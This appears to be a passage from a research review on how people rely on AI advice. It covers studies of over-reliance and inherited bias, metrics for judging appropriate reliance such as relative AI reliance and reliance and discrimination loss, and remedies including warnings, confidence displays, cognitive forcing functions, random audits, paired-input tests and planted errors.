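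It is also unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also knew more about AI and answered 77 per cent of the practice rounds correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. Yet once the researchers controlled for group, neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who followed wrong advice, so this analysis gives little reason to think that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them.

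Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. The Defense One headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), is a stronger claim, but the researchers did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also students taking a short survey for a small course bonus, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

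### Early errors in alert work

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied a task closer to a security analyst's job. Participants worked through alerts in a simulated security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's network. An AI tool recommended how seriously to take each alert and gave a short explanation. Some alerts were clearly harmless or malicious, while others were ambiguous or misleading. The researchers recorded decisions and response times, and periodically asked participants to explain their reasoning.

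Malamas and Koutras describe two main patterns. Some participants accepted more of the tool's recommendations as the session went on, and spent less time on them. Others saw misleading recommendations early, became sceptical, and kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved. Participants were also more likely to accept confidently worded recommendations than cautiously worded ones.

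This evidence is weak. The paper doesn't give the number of participants or any statistical tests, and some participants were not professional security analysts. Malamas and Koutras also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and experienced the same system behaviour. If so, the timing of early errors cannot explain why only some participants became sceptical.

The sceptics may have been the people who noticed those errors, perhaps because they were more skilled or more suspicious from the start. The effect of confident language is also uncertain. Unless the researchers varied the wording separately from the alerts, people may have accepted the confident recommendations because they came with alerts that were easier to judge.

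Lasting scepticism after early errors is plausible, since Lee and See report similar behaviour with other automation. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign some security analysts to see the errors early and others to see the same errors late. Malamas and Koutras's results are a reason to run that experiment, but can't replace it.

### Forecasting with a biased assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that forecasters given a deliberately biased assistant did better than a comparison group. The study's 991 online participants answered six questions in November 2023 about the end of that year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and what a US share index would be worth.

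One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, with instructions based on the habits of exceptionally good forecasters. A second group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect *base rates* (how often similar things have happened before). The comparison group had an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

The well-prompted assistant reduced the average error by 24 per cent relative to the comparison group and the biased assistant reduced it by 28 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The table gives errors in standardised units, where lower is better.

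| | Weaker chatbot | Well-prompted assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group measure, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group measure, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The researchers call the biased assistant "noisy", but when they asked it directly for forecasts, it overestimated all six quantities, by between 13 and 471 per cent. This helped on one question, which asked participants to predict the computing power of the Bitcoin network. The correct answer was an enormous number, and some participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer from people with the biased assistant was five orders of magnitude higher, and closer to the truth.

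Without that question, the well-prompted assistant reduced the average error by 41 per cent and the biased assistant reduced it by 29 per cent, a significant difference. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation. Still, the confusion over Bitcoin is a good reason not to treat the two assistants as equally useful.

The group measure uses medians, so a few very large mistakes have little effect on it. Without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant's group did almost twice as badly on this measure as the comparison group, even though its average individual error was lower. One explanation is that the assistant kept some people from making wild guesses but pushed many others in the same wrong direction. If so, an agency that combines its analysts' forecasts would get a worse result, because the shared bias would not average out. With all six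 questions, however, the biased assistant's group did best, and Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about group accuracy.

The gains show that a poor assistant can help people who have little idea of the right answer. Someone who doesn't know whether 500 or 50,000 migrants arrive in a typical month may benefit from an estimate several times too high. Schoenegger and colleagues also suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made participants think harder.

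But the experiment does not show that bias is harmless. Nor does it show that either assistant was better than none, because there was no group without a chatbot. The researchers think it unlikely that the assistants did worse than no AI, but acknowledge that they did not test this. Participants used the assistant in one session, more than five weeks before the outcomes, so they could not learn from its errors.

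Professional analysts might gain less because they already know the usual range of figures in their field, but they would still be exposed to the bias. Schoenegger and colleagues found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled participants. However, they measured skill with a few short questions and could not identify consistently excellent forecasters.

### Influence before there is an answer to check

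An aircraft-identification aid gives people an answer to accept or reject. A language model can also influence an analyst much earlier, by suggesting how to frame a question, which explanations to consider and which documents to read. One argument is that this makes generative AI more like a co-author than an ordinary tool in intelligence work.

Suppose an analyst asks a model why protests in a province have stopped. It suggests police pressure, bad weather and government concessions. The analyst carefully tests all three and rejects two, but never considers that the government may have bribed the organisers, although several interviews indicated this. A reviewer of the finished report can check the reasoning about the three explanations and still not realise that a fourth is missing.

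According to the same argument, the model's influence can spread through an organisation. Junior analysts who take their questions to a model may have fewer conversations with senior colleagues, and so fewer chances to learn how to judge evidence. Analysts who use similar models may settle on the same mainstream interpretation, and those under time pressure may end up just editing the model's drafts. Managers then have to assess reports without knowing which ideas came from the analyst.

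These predictions are based mainly on theories about how people think with the help of colleagues and tools, not on measurements of analysts' work. Some have support from other settings, such as the experiments in which fluent text increased trust whether or not it was true. The evidence that analysts will converge is less clear, since the forecasting experiment found no consistent loss of group accuracy. Testing the predictions about training and management would require studies of whole teams, because an experiment on individuals cannot show what happens to mentoring or review.

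None of these studies followed working intelligence analysts as they used a biased tool for months. Over that time, analysts might discover the bias by comparing notes or reading original documents. They might also adopt the bias, as some of Vicente and Matute's participants appeared to do within a single session, and pass it on through reports that their colleagues cite.

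## How researchers measure whether reliance is appropriate

Even after following analysts through months of work with a biased tool, a researcher would need a way to decide whether they had relied on it when they should have. Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on how to do this. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 16 reported how accurate people's final decisions were, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Twenty included questions about people's impressions, such as their trust in the system or confidence in their own decisions.

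These measures are easier to compare with an example. A person answers 100 yes-or-no questions about a set of documents, sees an AI tool's answer to each, and may then change their own. The person's first answers are right on 70 questions, and the tool's answers are right on 80.

| Before the advice | Questions | What the person does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps every answer | 60 |
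| Only the tool right | 20 | Switches in 12 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 10 | Keeps the answer in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps every answer | 0 |

### What trust scores, agreement and accuracy leave out

A trust questionnaire records a person's opinion of the tool, but people with very different opinions could rely on it in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI system with what they did. Those who reported more reliance also followed its advice more often (*r* = 0.425), but their answers accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, so a low score may come from someone who checks carefully or from someone who rejects good advice.

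In the example, the person's final answer matches the tool's on 88 of the 100 questions, so the agreement rate is 88 per cent. This rate is a poor measure of how well the person used the tool. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculated the range of accuracy that each level of agreement allows. With a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who agrees with it on 88 questions could get as many as 92 right, if all 12 disagreements corrected the tool's mistakes, or as few as 68, if all 12 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

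Joint accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, is 76 per cent, which is better than the person alone but worse than the tool. We can't tell from this figure whether the person followed the tool too rarely, too often or on the wrong questions. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which two people both reach 60 per cent accuracy with a tool that is right 70 per cent of the time. One follows 30 per cent of its advice, all of it correct, while the other follows 90 per cent and rejects only correct advice.

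Accuracy can also rise simply because people follow advice more often. If people cannot tell this tool's good advice from its bad, following it 90 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent raises their accuracy from 50 to 66 per cent.

Something similar may have happened in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Adding written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance, which counts both following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers presented the advice. But they found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. The AI's advice was correct for 75 per cent of the cars. If explanations had simply made people follow all advice 4 percentage points more often, the score would have risen 3 points from the correct advice and fallen 1 point from the wrong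 advice, a net gain of 2.

### Two rates for the cases where advice matters

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. They ask people for an answer before the advice and another after it, and calculate two rates:

- *relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer
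- *relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer

In the example, relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent.

Leaving out the initial agreements makes a large difference. The person's final answer matched the tool's on 72 of the 80 questions the tool got right, or 90 per cent, but on 60 of those questions the person had already given the right answer without help.

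The two rates need to be read together, because someone who always switches scores 100 per cent on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Whenever the two add up to 100 per cent, the person switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. Here, the person switched on 12 of 20 questions when the tool was right and on 6 of 10 when it was wrong. Both are 60 per cent, so these results give no evidence that the person could tell good advice from bad.

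The same check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it most.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
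| Trust, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Explanations made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right (*p* = 0.05), although their trust ratings hardly changed. Without explanations, participants switched about 30 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but because the two rates are so similar, participants seem mostly to have stuck to their first answer. With explanations, the rates were 39 and 31 per cent. That gap is more encouraging, but the researchers tested the two rates separately, so it is less certain that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

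Other explanations have moved the two rates in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples of similar cases than when they only highlighted features of the case. Relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both results would be expected if examples made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right. Averaging the two rates could have hidden this pattern.

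A single combined score can also mislead. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini's *Calibrating Reliance* reports an average appropriate reliance of only 28 per cent in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals. When the clinician and the AI were both right, its score counts the case as appropriate reliance only if the clinician became more confident. Suppose both are right in 70 of 100 cases, and the clinician's confidence rises in ten of them. They disagree in another 25, and the clinician settles on the right diagnosis every time. In the last five, both are wrong and the clinician's confidence doesn't change. This clinician makes the right diagnosis 95 per cent of the time but scores 35 per cent for appropriate reliance.

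In the same simulations, clinicians changed their diagnosis in only about 28 per cent of disagreements with the AI, even though it was right about 80 per cent of the time in most of the studies. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that rejecting good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

Both rates also require participants to answer before they see the AI's recommendation, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people at work often see the recommendation from the start. Committing to an answer first may also make people less willing to change it. The rates may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave at work, especially since 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants.

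### When the answer key shares the tool's bias

All of these measures except the trust questionnaire and the agreement rate need an answer key. If the key has the same bias as the tool, people who accept the tool's biased answers will appear to rely on it appropriately.

In the example, the person wrongly followed the tool on six questions. Suppose the answer key has the same wrong answer as the tool on four of them. Those four would then count as cases where the tool was right and the person was wise to switch.

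| | Correct key | Biased key |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Joint accuracy | 76% | 80% |

Every measure has improved, although the person did the same thing. With the correct key, they showed no ability to judge advice. Now they seem to have some, because they switch 67 per cent of the time when the tool is "right" and 33 per cent when it is "wrong".

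The effect on the rates depends on which answers the key gets wrong. Suppose the key shared the tool's bias on five of the ten questions where only the person was right. If the person had switched to the tool's answer on three of those five, the rates would stay at 60 and 40 per cent. If the key shared the bias on only two questions, and the person had kept their own answer on both, the rates would fall to 55 and 25 per cent, and the person would lose credit for spotting the bias. It is also plausible that the key's errors would fall mostly on questions where the person switched, which would raise both rates, because an error that persuades the people in an experiment may also have persuaded the people who wrote the key.

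An answer key can also be biased because it records the wrong thing. Researchers often have to use a *proxy label*, an available record that stands in for what they want to know, such as a supervisor's rating in place of job performance. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) identifies five sources of bias in such labels and finds that only a small fraction of earlier experiments on human-AI decisions examined anything related to them.

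Suppose researchers tested doctors' reliance on the hospital algorithm that used health care costs as a stand-in for illness, and judged its scores against patients' later costs. A doctor who overrode a low score because a Black patient was seriously ill would often appear to have rejected good advice.

Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dataset whose creators had paid people to write the fake reviews, so nobody had to judge afterwards which were fake. Researchers can do the same for an analyst's tool by planting an omission in a summary, though they can plant only the kinds of omission they think of.

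### How much better the person could have done

Even with a perfect answer key, the two rates depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. If a tool is right in nine out of ten similar cases and the person in only one, it is sensible to follow the tool in all ten. The case the tool got wrong would still count as over-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people instead with an ideal decision-maker. It sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the one with the higher expected *payoff*. The payoff is the value the researcher assigns to a decision's outcome, so some mistakes can count more than others.

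In the example, suppose each right answer earns one point and the tool is much better with recent documents than with old ones. Of the 30 questions on which the person and the tool disagree, 20 concern recent documents, and the tool is right on 18 of these. The other 10 concern old documents, and the tool is right on only 2. The best policy is to follow the tool on recent documents and keep one's own answer on old ones.

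| Policy | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 70 |
| Always follow the tool | 80 |
| Follow the tool on recent documents only | 86 |
| Make the best choices while following the tool in 18 disagreements | 84.4 |
| What the person did | 76 |

Guo and colleagues call the better of the two fixed policies, here 80 points, the *rational baseline*. They call the best achievable result, 86 points, the *rational benchmark*. The six-point difference is the most anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case.

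The person fell ten points short of the benchmark, and the framework divides this loss into two parts. They followed the tool in 18 of the 30 disagreements, but the best policy was to follow it in 20. If they had still followed it 18 times but chosen those cases as well as possible, they would have earned 84.4 points on average. The *reliance loss*, which comes from following the tool too much or too little overall, is 86 − 84.4, or 1.6 points. The *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, is 84.4 − 76, or 8.4 points. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the possible gain, which is six points here, to compare experiments with different payoffs.

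The framework indicates that the person needs to learn when the tool is good, and that simply raising or lowering their trust would not help much. A researcher who had only the two rates would know that the person made eight mistakes by ignoring good advice and six by accepting bad advice, and might try to change their overall level of trust instead. The framework also sets a realistic target, since even the ideal decision-maker would score only 90 per cent on AI reliance and 80 per cent on self-reliance.

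Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with an AI of similar ability. The AI's explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the drop came from following it on the wrong questions.

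In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have gained from the participants' answers. Researchers could therefore learn little from it about whether people and AI can do better together. In the third experiment, where people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, making them answer before they saw the AI's advice brought their overall reliance closer to the ideal level, but discrimination loss was slightly higher.

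The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. No two hotel reviews are the same, for example, so researchers cannot count how often the AI is right about identical ones. Guo and colleagues' main estimate assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known each outcome, which sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate the discrimination loss. A more cautious estimate, which grouped similar cases, also supported their conclusions. The framework also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, but someone estimating a quantity may settle on a figure in between.

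The framework also does not detect a biased answer key. With the answer key that shares four of the tool's errors, the person in the example would earn 80 points instead of 76, and always following the tool would earn 84 instead of 80.

### Problems that have no answer key

Benk and Sokol object that, besides a known correct answer, calibration requires a stable standard for judging the AI and a fixed set of goals and options, which open-ended decisions often lack.

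They illustrate this with a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and is injured. Every measure in this section would count the case as a success because the hiker followed correct advice. But path length was a poor basis for the decision. The hiker might have done better to look for shelter, wait for the fog to clear or turn back, and a test of whether people follow correct advice about path length would leave out those options.

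An AI system can also change what the user wants. An analyst who asks whether a ceasefire is holding may receive a careful count of violations and begin to treat the count as what matters. If the count is accurate and the analyst trusts it, the analyst's trust is perfectly calibrated, but the analyst may still overlook that both armies are preparing an offensive. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies personal and moral decisions, where there may be no single correct answer even in principle.

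Benk and Sokol apply the same criticism to Guo and colleagues' framework. Its ideal decision-maker needs known payoffs and a fixed list of options, but working these out beforehand is the hardest part of an open-ended decision. They would prefer to judge whether the decision-maker framed the problem well and chose a suitable strategy. They concede that this is difficult, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success, even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

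Many open-ended tasks contain parts that someone can check. A colleague can establish whether a cited interview exists, whether the tool's account of it is accurate, and whether a summary omits the interviews that contradict official statistics, even if nobody can prove why a ceasefire failed. Researchers can calculate the two rates and both kinds of loss for those parts if they get the correct answers independently of the tool.

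Some framing problems can also be checked. If several documents mention bribery but the tool's list of explanations omits it, someone who reads the documents can tell that the list is incomplete without knowing whether bribery was the true cause. An analyst can also write down the question and the criteria for a good answer before opening the tool, then compare them with the finished report. This would show whether the question had changed, but not whether the change was an improvement.

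This reply works only if researchers report the parts separately. An analyst may know how far to trust a tool's quotations and still give too much weight to its assessment of which quotations matter. A good score on the checkable parts might make this worse if the analyst takes it as evidence that those assessments are equally sound.

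## Ways to correct misplaced trust

Remedies for misplaced trust can change what users know about a system, how they make decisions, or how many of the system's errors people find. Only some remedies can reveal an undetected bias. Others raise or lower trust overall, which helps people who trusted the system too little or too much but doesn't tell them which outputs to doubt.

### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

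A warning is the easiest remedy to apply. Vicente and Matute tested several warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using the tissue-sample task from their earlier work on inherited bias. The AI aid was again wrong about every sample with one mixture of dark and light cells and right about all the others. Participants classified 60 samples with the aid and then 25 without it.

In Experiment 1, 175 students used the aid, which was wrong 16.7 per cent of the time. Some read that 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In Experiment 2, half of 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 participants and added a group that read the warning but never had the aid. The table shows how often people misclassified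 the kind of sample that the aid always got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase, no aid |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
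| Experiment 3: never had the aid | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. The results of Experiment 1 favored the error-rate wording, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted phase.

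In Experiment 2, the general warning roughly halved the errors that people made after the aid was gone. In Experiment 3, the same warning made almost no difference while people had the aid, and those who had read it made eight times as many errors as people working alone. In the second phase, the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had the aid, but the warned group did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the warning reduced inherited bias, but the evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

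These messages told people that the aid could be wrong but not what it was wrong about. In Experiment 1, the students who had read nothing estimated the aid's error rate at 22 per cent, closer to the truth than the other two groups' estimates (27 and 35 per cent). Yet knowing roughly how often the aid failed didn't help these students, who followed its biased labels most often.

Suppose an AI tool slants 20 of an analyst's 100 summaries, and all 20 are among the 25 that cover interviews contradicting official statistics. The analyst has time to check 25 summaries, and a check always detects a slant. An analyst who knows only that 20 per cent are slanted will choose at random and find about five, while one who knows where the tool goes wrong will check the 25 summaries of those interviews and find all 20.

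A warning can also make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias. Distrust did little harm in the tissue task, because people could do it almost perfectly alone, but it does more harm on harder tasks. If a tool is right 90 per cent of the time and its user 70 per cent, a warning that makes the user ignore the tool on 30 random questions out of 100 will lead to about six more wrong answers.

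### Describing a system's weaknesses

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested a more specific kind of disclosure. In it, 418 people in the UK rated 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Beforehand, four of the five groups saw either no examples of the AI's predictions, two confident ones, two unsure ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction.

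After the researchers adjusted for differences such as people's general willingness to trust AI, these introductions had no significant effect on overall trust in the system. But people who had learned about the weakness rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples. The two groups also differed in how closely their trust matched the AI's performance on three of six performance measures. Whether the AI was confident or unsure in the examples made no difference.

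Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants never learned which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

The researchers suggest that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration on the individual ratings, and the introduction about 3 per cent. But they defined calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on the set that person saw. If everyone gave a rating of 70, people who saw a set on which the AI was right 70 per cent of the time would look perfectly calibrated and people who saw a harder set would not, even though nobody had learned anything from the cases. The set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

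### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display gives users a reason to rely on some outputs more than others. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle alone, participants saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. They could then change their own answer.

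The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance and made half of them wrong. In eight puzzles the confidence label was accurate, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. In seven the label was misleading because this was reversed, and in the other five it showed medium confidence. Advice with an accurate label raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with a misleading label raised it by 2. People tended to accept wrong answers labeled high confidence and reject right answers labeled low confidence.

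Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label was misleading, since they rated the advice slightly less useful in those cases. A simpler explanation is that they followed the labels throughout, which helped them on eight puzzles and hurt them on seven. They also all solved the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

A confidence display can reveal an undetected bias only if the system is less confident where it is biased. For example, a confidence score for the hospital algorithm's cost predictions could have been accurate without showing that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

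The way a system displays uncertainty also affects whether people check its answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

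Shading raised people's rate of agreement with the model from 67 to 73 per cent. People who saw scores for each step opened links on about 32 per cent of questions and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent in the group without a display. None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate.

Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the kinds of uncertainty estimates that current models provide, which are often overconfident. Better estimates might have improved accuracy. But detailed scores could make omissions harder to find if they keep people from consulting other sources, where the missing material would be.

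### Explanations and other ways to adjust trust

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to a system's capability. Showing people confidence levels and updates about reliability helped in several studies, though information about uncertainty sometimes increased their workload.

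Some kinds of explanation improved calibration, while others had no effect. One study found that explanations helped only when the system was unreliable, and another found that their benefits shrank as the task became harder. These limits are consistent with the study of clinicians, who gained no clear protection from coloured maps of a biased model's reasoning. Vicente and Matute also cite a later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together.

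One of the more promising ideas in the review is to intervene only when people rely on the system too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada found that people who received prompts at those moments did better than people who saw the system's performance all the time. But to time the prompts, designers need to know how accurate the system is in each situation. If they don't know about a bias, the prompts will encourage people to accept the biased answers.

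Other researchers have tried to restore trust after a failure by having the system apologise or promise to do better. The studies in the review had conflicting results on whether this works. In one, such messages improved people's opinion of a robot's goodwill and integrity but generally not of its ability, which is sensible because an apology doesn't make a system more accurate.

Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 studies. None were field studies, and only two concerned medicine. The most common test was whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one, but people can do that while trusting both far too much.

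### Deciding first and stopping to think

Another approach is to change the order in which people see and do things. *Cognitive forcing functions*, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, interrupt a quick decision and make people think before they continue. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people recruited online.

Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. Some worked without AI. Others immediately saw an AI's suggestion and an explanation, and one version added a note when the AI was unsure. The rest had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

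These three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose the design users liked best would therefore probably choose a less effective one.

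People who enjoy mental effort also gained more from the forcing designs than people who don't. Buçinca and colleagues looked for this difference because earlier work had suggested that complex interfaces benefit these people more.

Users who have their own evidence can expose a hidden bias in an AI tool by forming a judgement before they see its output. An analyst who reads the interviews before opening the AI's summary will know what the summary left out. This method fails if the analyst already tends to give the interviews too little weight, because the analyst and the summary will then agree. It is also less effective once the tool has changed the analyst's judgement, as happened to Glickman and Sharot's participants.

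People using generative AI often review a plan or a long draft instead of a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered how changing a key step would affect the result, some did both, and some did neither.

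The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. But users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so, as in the meal experiment, their opinions were not a reliable guide to what worked. The researchers also concluded that combining the two types of question may be ineffective or even harmful.

Asking questions about a plan can reveal a bias before it reaches the text. If the plan is to establish the facts from official statistics and then illustrate them with interviews, a question about its assumptions may lead the analyst to notice that the interviews can never contradict the statistics. This works only when the slant is visible in the plan, and a model can still write a slanted summary from a balanced plan.

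Too many interruptions can be counterproductive. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some researchers have found that forcing functions worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A 30-second wait before each of 200 decisions also adds an hour and 40 minutes of delay.

### Auditing a random sample

To find errors that users have missed, an auditor picks outputs at random, whether or not they look suspicious, and compares them with the original evidence.

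If auditors check 200 outputs and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1.5 per cent. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of 200 correct outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is 1.49 per cent, and smaller when *p* is higher. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked gives a quick approximation of the upper limit.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error in the work they check. If they recognise only one slanted summary in ten, the 1.5 per cent limit covers only the errors they can recognise, and the true rate could be almost 15 per cent. Auditors who read only the summaries could give a clean report on a tool that omits important evidence every day. They should read the documents and note what matters before they see the tool's summary, so that it does not influence them as the existing grades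 influenced the Greek teachers.

A low overall error rate can also hide a serious problem in a small group of cases. Suppose 2 per cent of reports come from one province, and the tool gets half of those wrong. These errors affect only 1 per cent of all reports, so a random sample of 200 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none of them. A random sample of ten reports from that province has only a 0.1 per cent chance of containing none. Auditors should therefore sample separately from places where they suspect a bias, and also take a general sample in case they suspect the wrong places.

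### Changing one feature at a time

Even an auditor with all the evidence may find nothing wrong with any single decision by a biased hiring tool. Paired inputs, the method Trabelsi and colleagues used for salary estimates, can expose such a bias. The tester submits an application twice, changing only one feature, such as the applicant's name.

This takes a much smaller sample than the 1,560 applicants per group that the hiring manager needed to detect a gap of 5 points. With pairs, only those with different results matter. If *s* is the share of pairs with different results and *g* is the gap, the number of pairs needed is

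*n* ≈ [1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − *g*²)]² / *g*²

Suppose the tool shortlists only the first version in 6 per cent of pairs and only the second in 1 per cent. Then *s* is 0.07, *g* is 0.05 and *n* is about 220 pairs, which the tester can run in an afternoon.

An analyst can test a summarising tool in the same way, using two versions of a file. One contains interviews that support the official statistics, and the other contains interviews of the same length and detail that contradict them. If the tool regularly gives the contradicting interviews less space, it has a bias that no single summary would have revealed. Because language models can give different answers to identical requests, the analyst should also submit some files twice to see how much the summaries vary by chance.

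The method finds only biases that someone thinks to test for. It also shows that a feature affects the output without showing whether it should. A medical tool should often give different advice to patients of different ages, so a doctor still has to judge which differences are justified. Changing one feature may also suggest changes in others, since a name can signal a person's social class as well as their ethnicity.

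### Planting errors to measure the noticing rate

Besides testing a system with audits and paired inputs, an organization can plant errors to test the people who check it. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. Because they know how many images they added, they can calculate what share the screeners find.

A manager could add 40 faulty summaries to an analyst's normal work, 20 with an invented source and 20 with an important interview missing. If the analyst catches 19 of the invented sources and two of the omissions, the estimated detection rates are 95 and 10 per cent. These results would show the analyst that noticing no omissions is very weak evidence that there are none.

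The manager can use these rates to estimate the tool's true error rate, but only with enough planted errors. If the analyst catches 2 out of 20, their noticing rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent, which is too wide to be much use. If they catch 20 out of 200, the range narrows to between 6 and 15 per cent. If they have also noticed omissions in 2 per cent of real summaries, the true omission rate is then between about 13 and 32 per cent.

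Planted errors should appear during ordinary work, because people who know they are taking a test will look harder. These errors may also help keep people alert, since someone who finds one now and then has a reason to continue checking.

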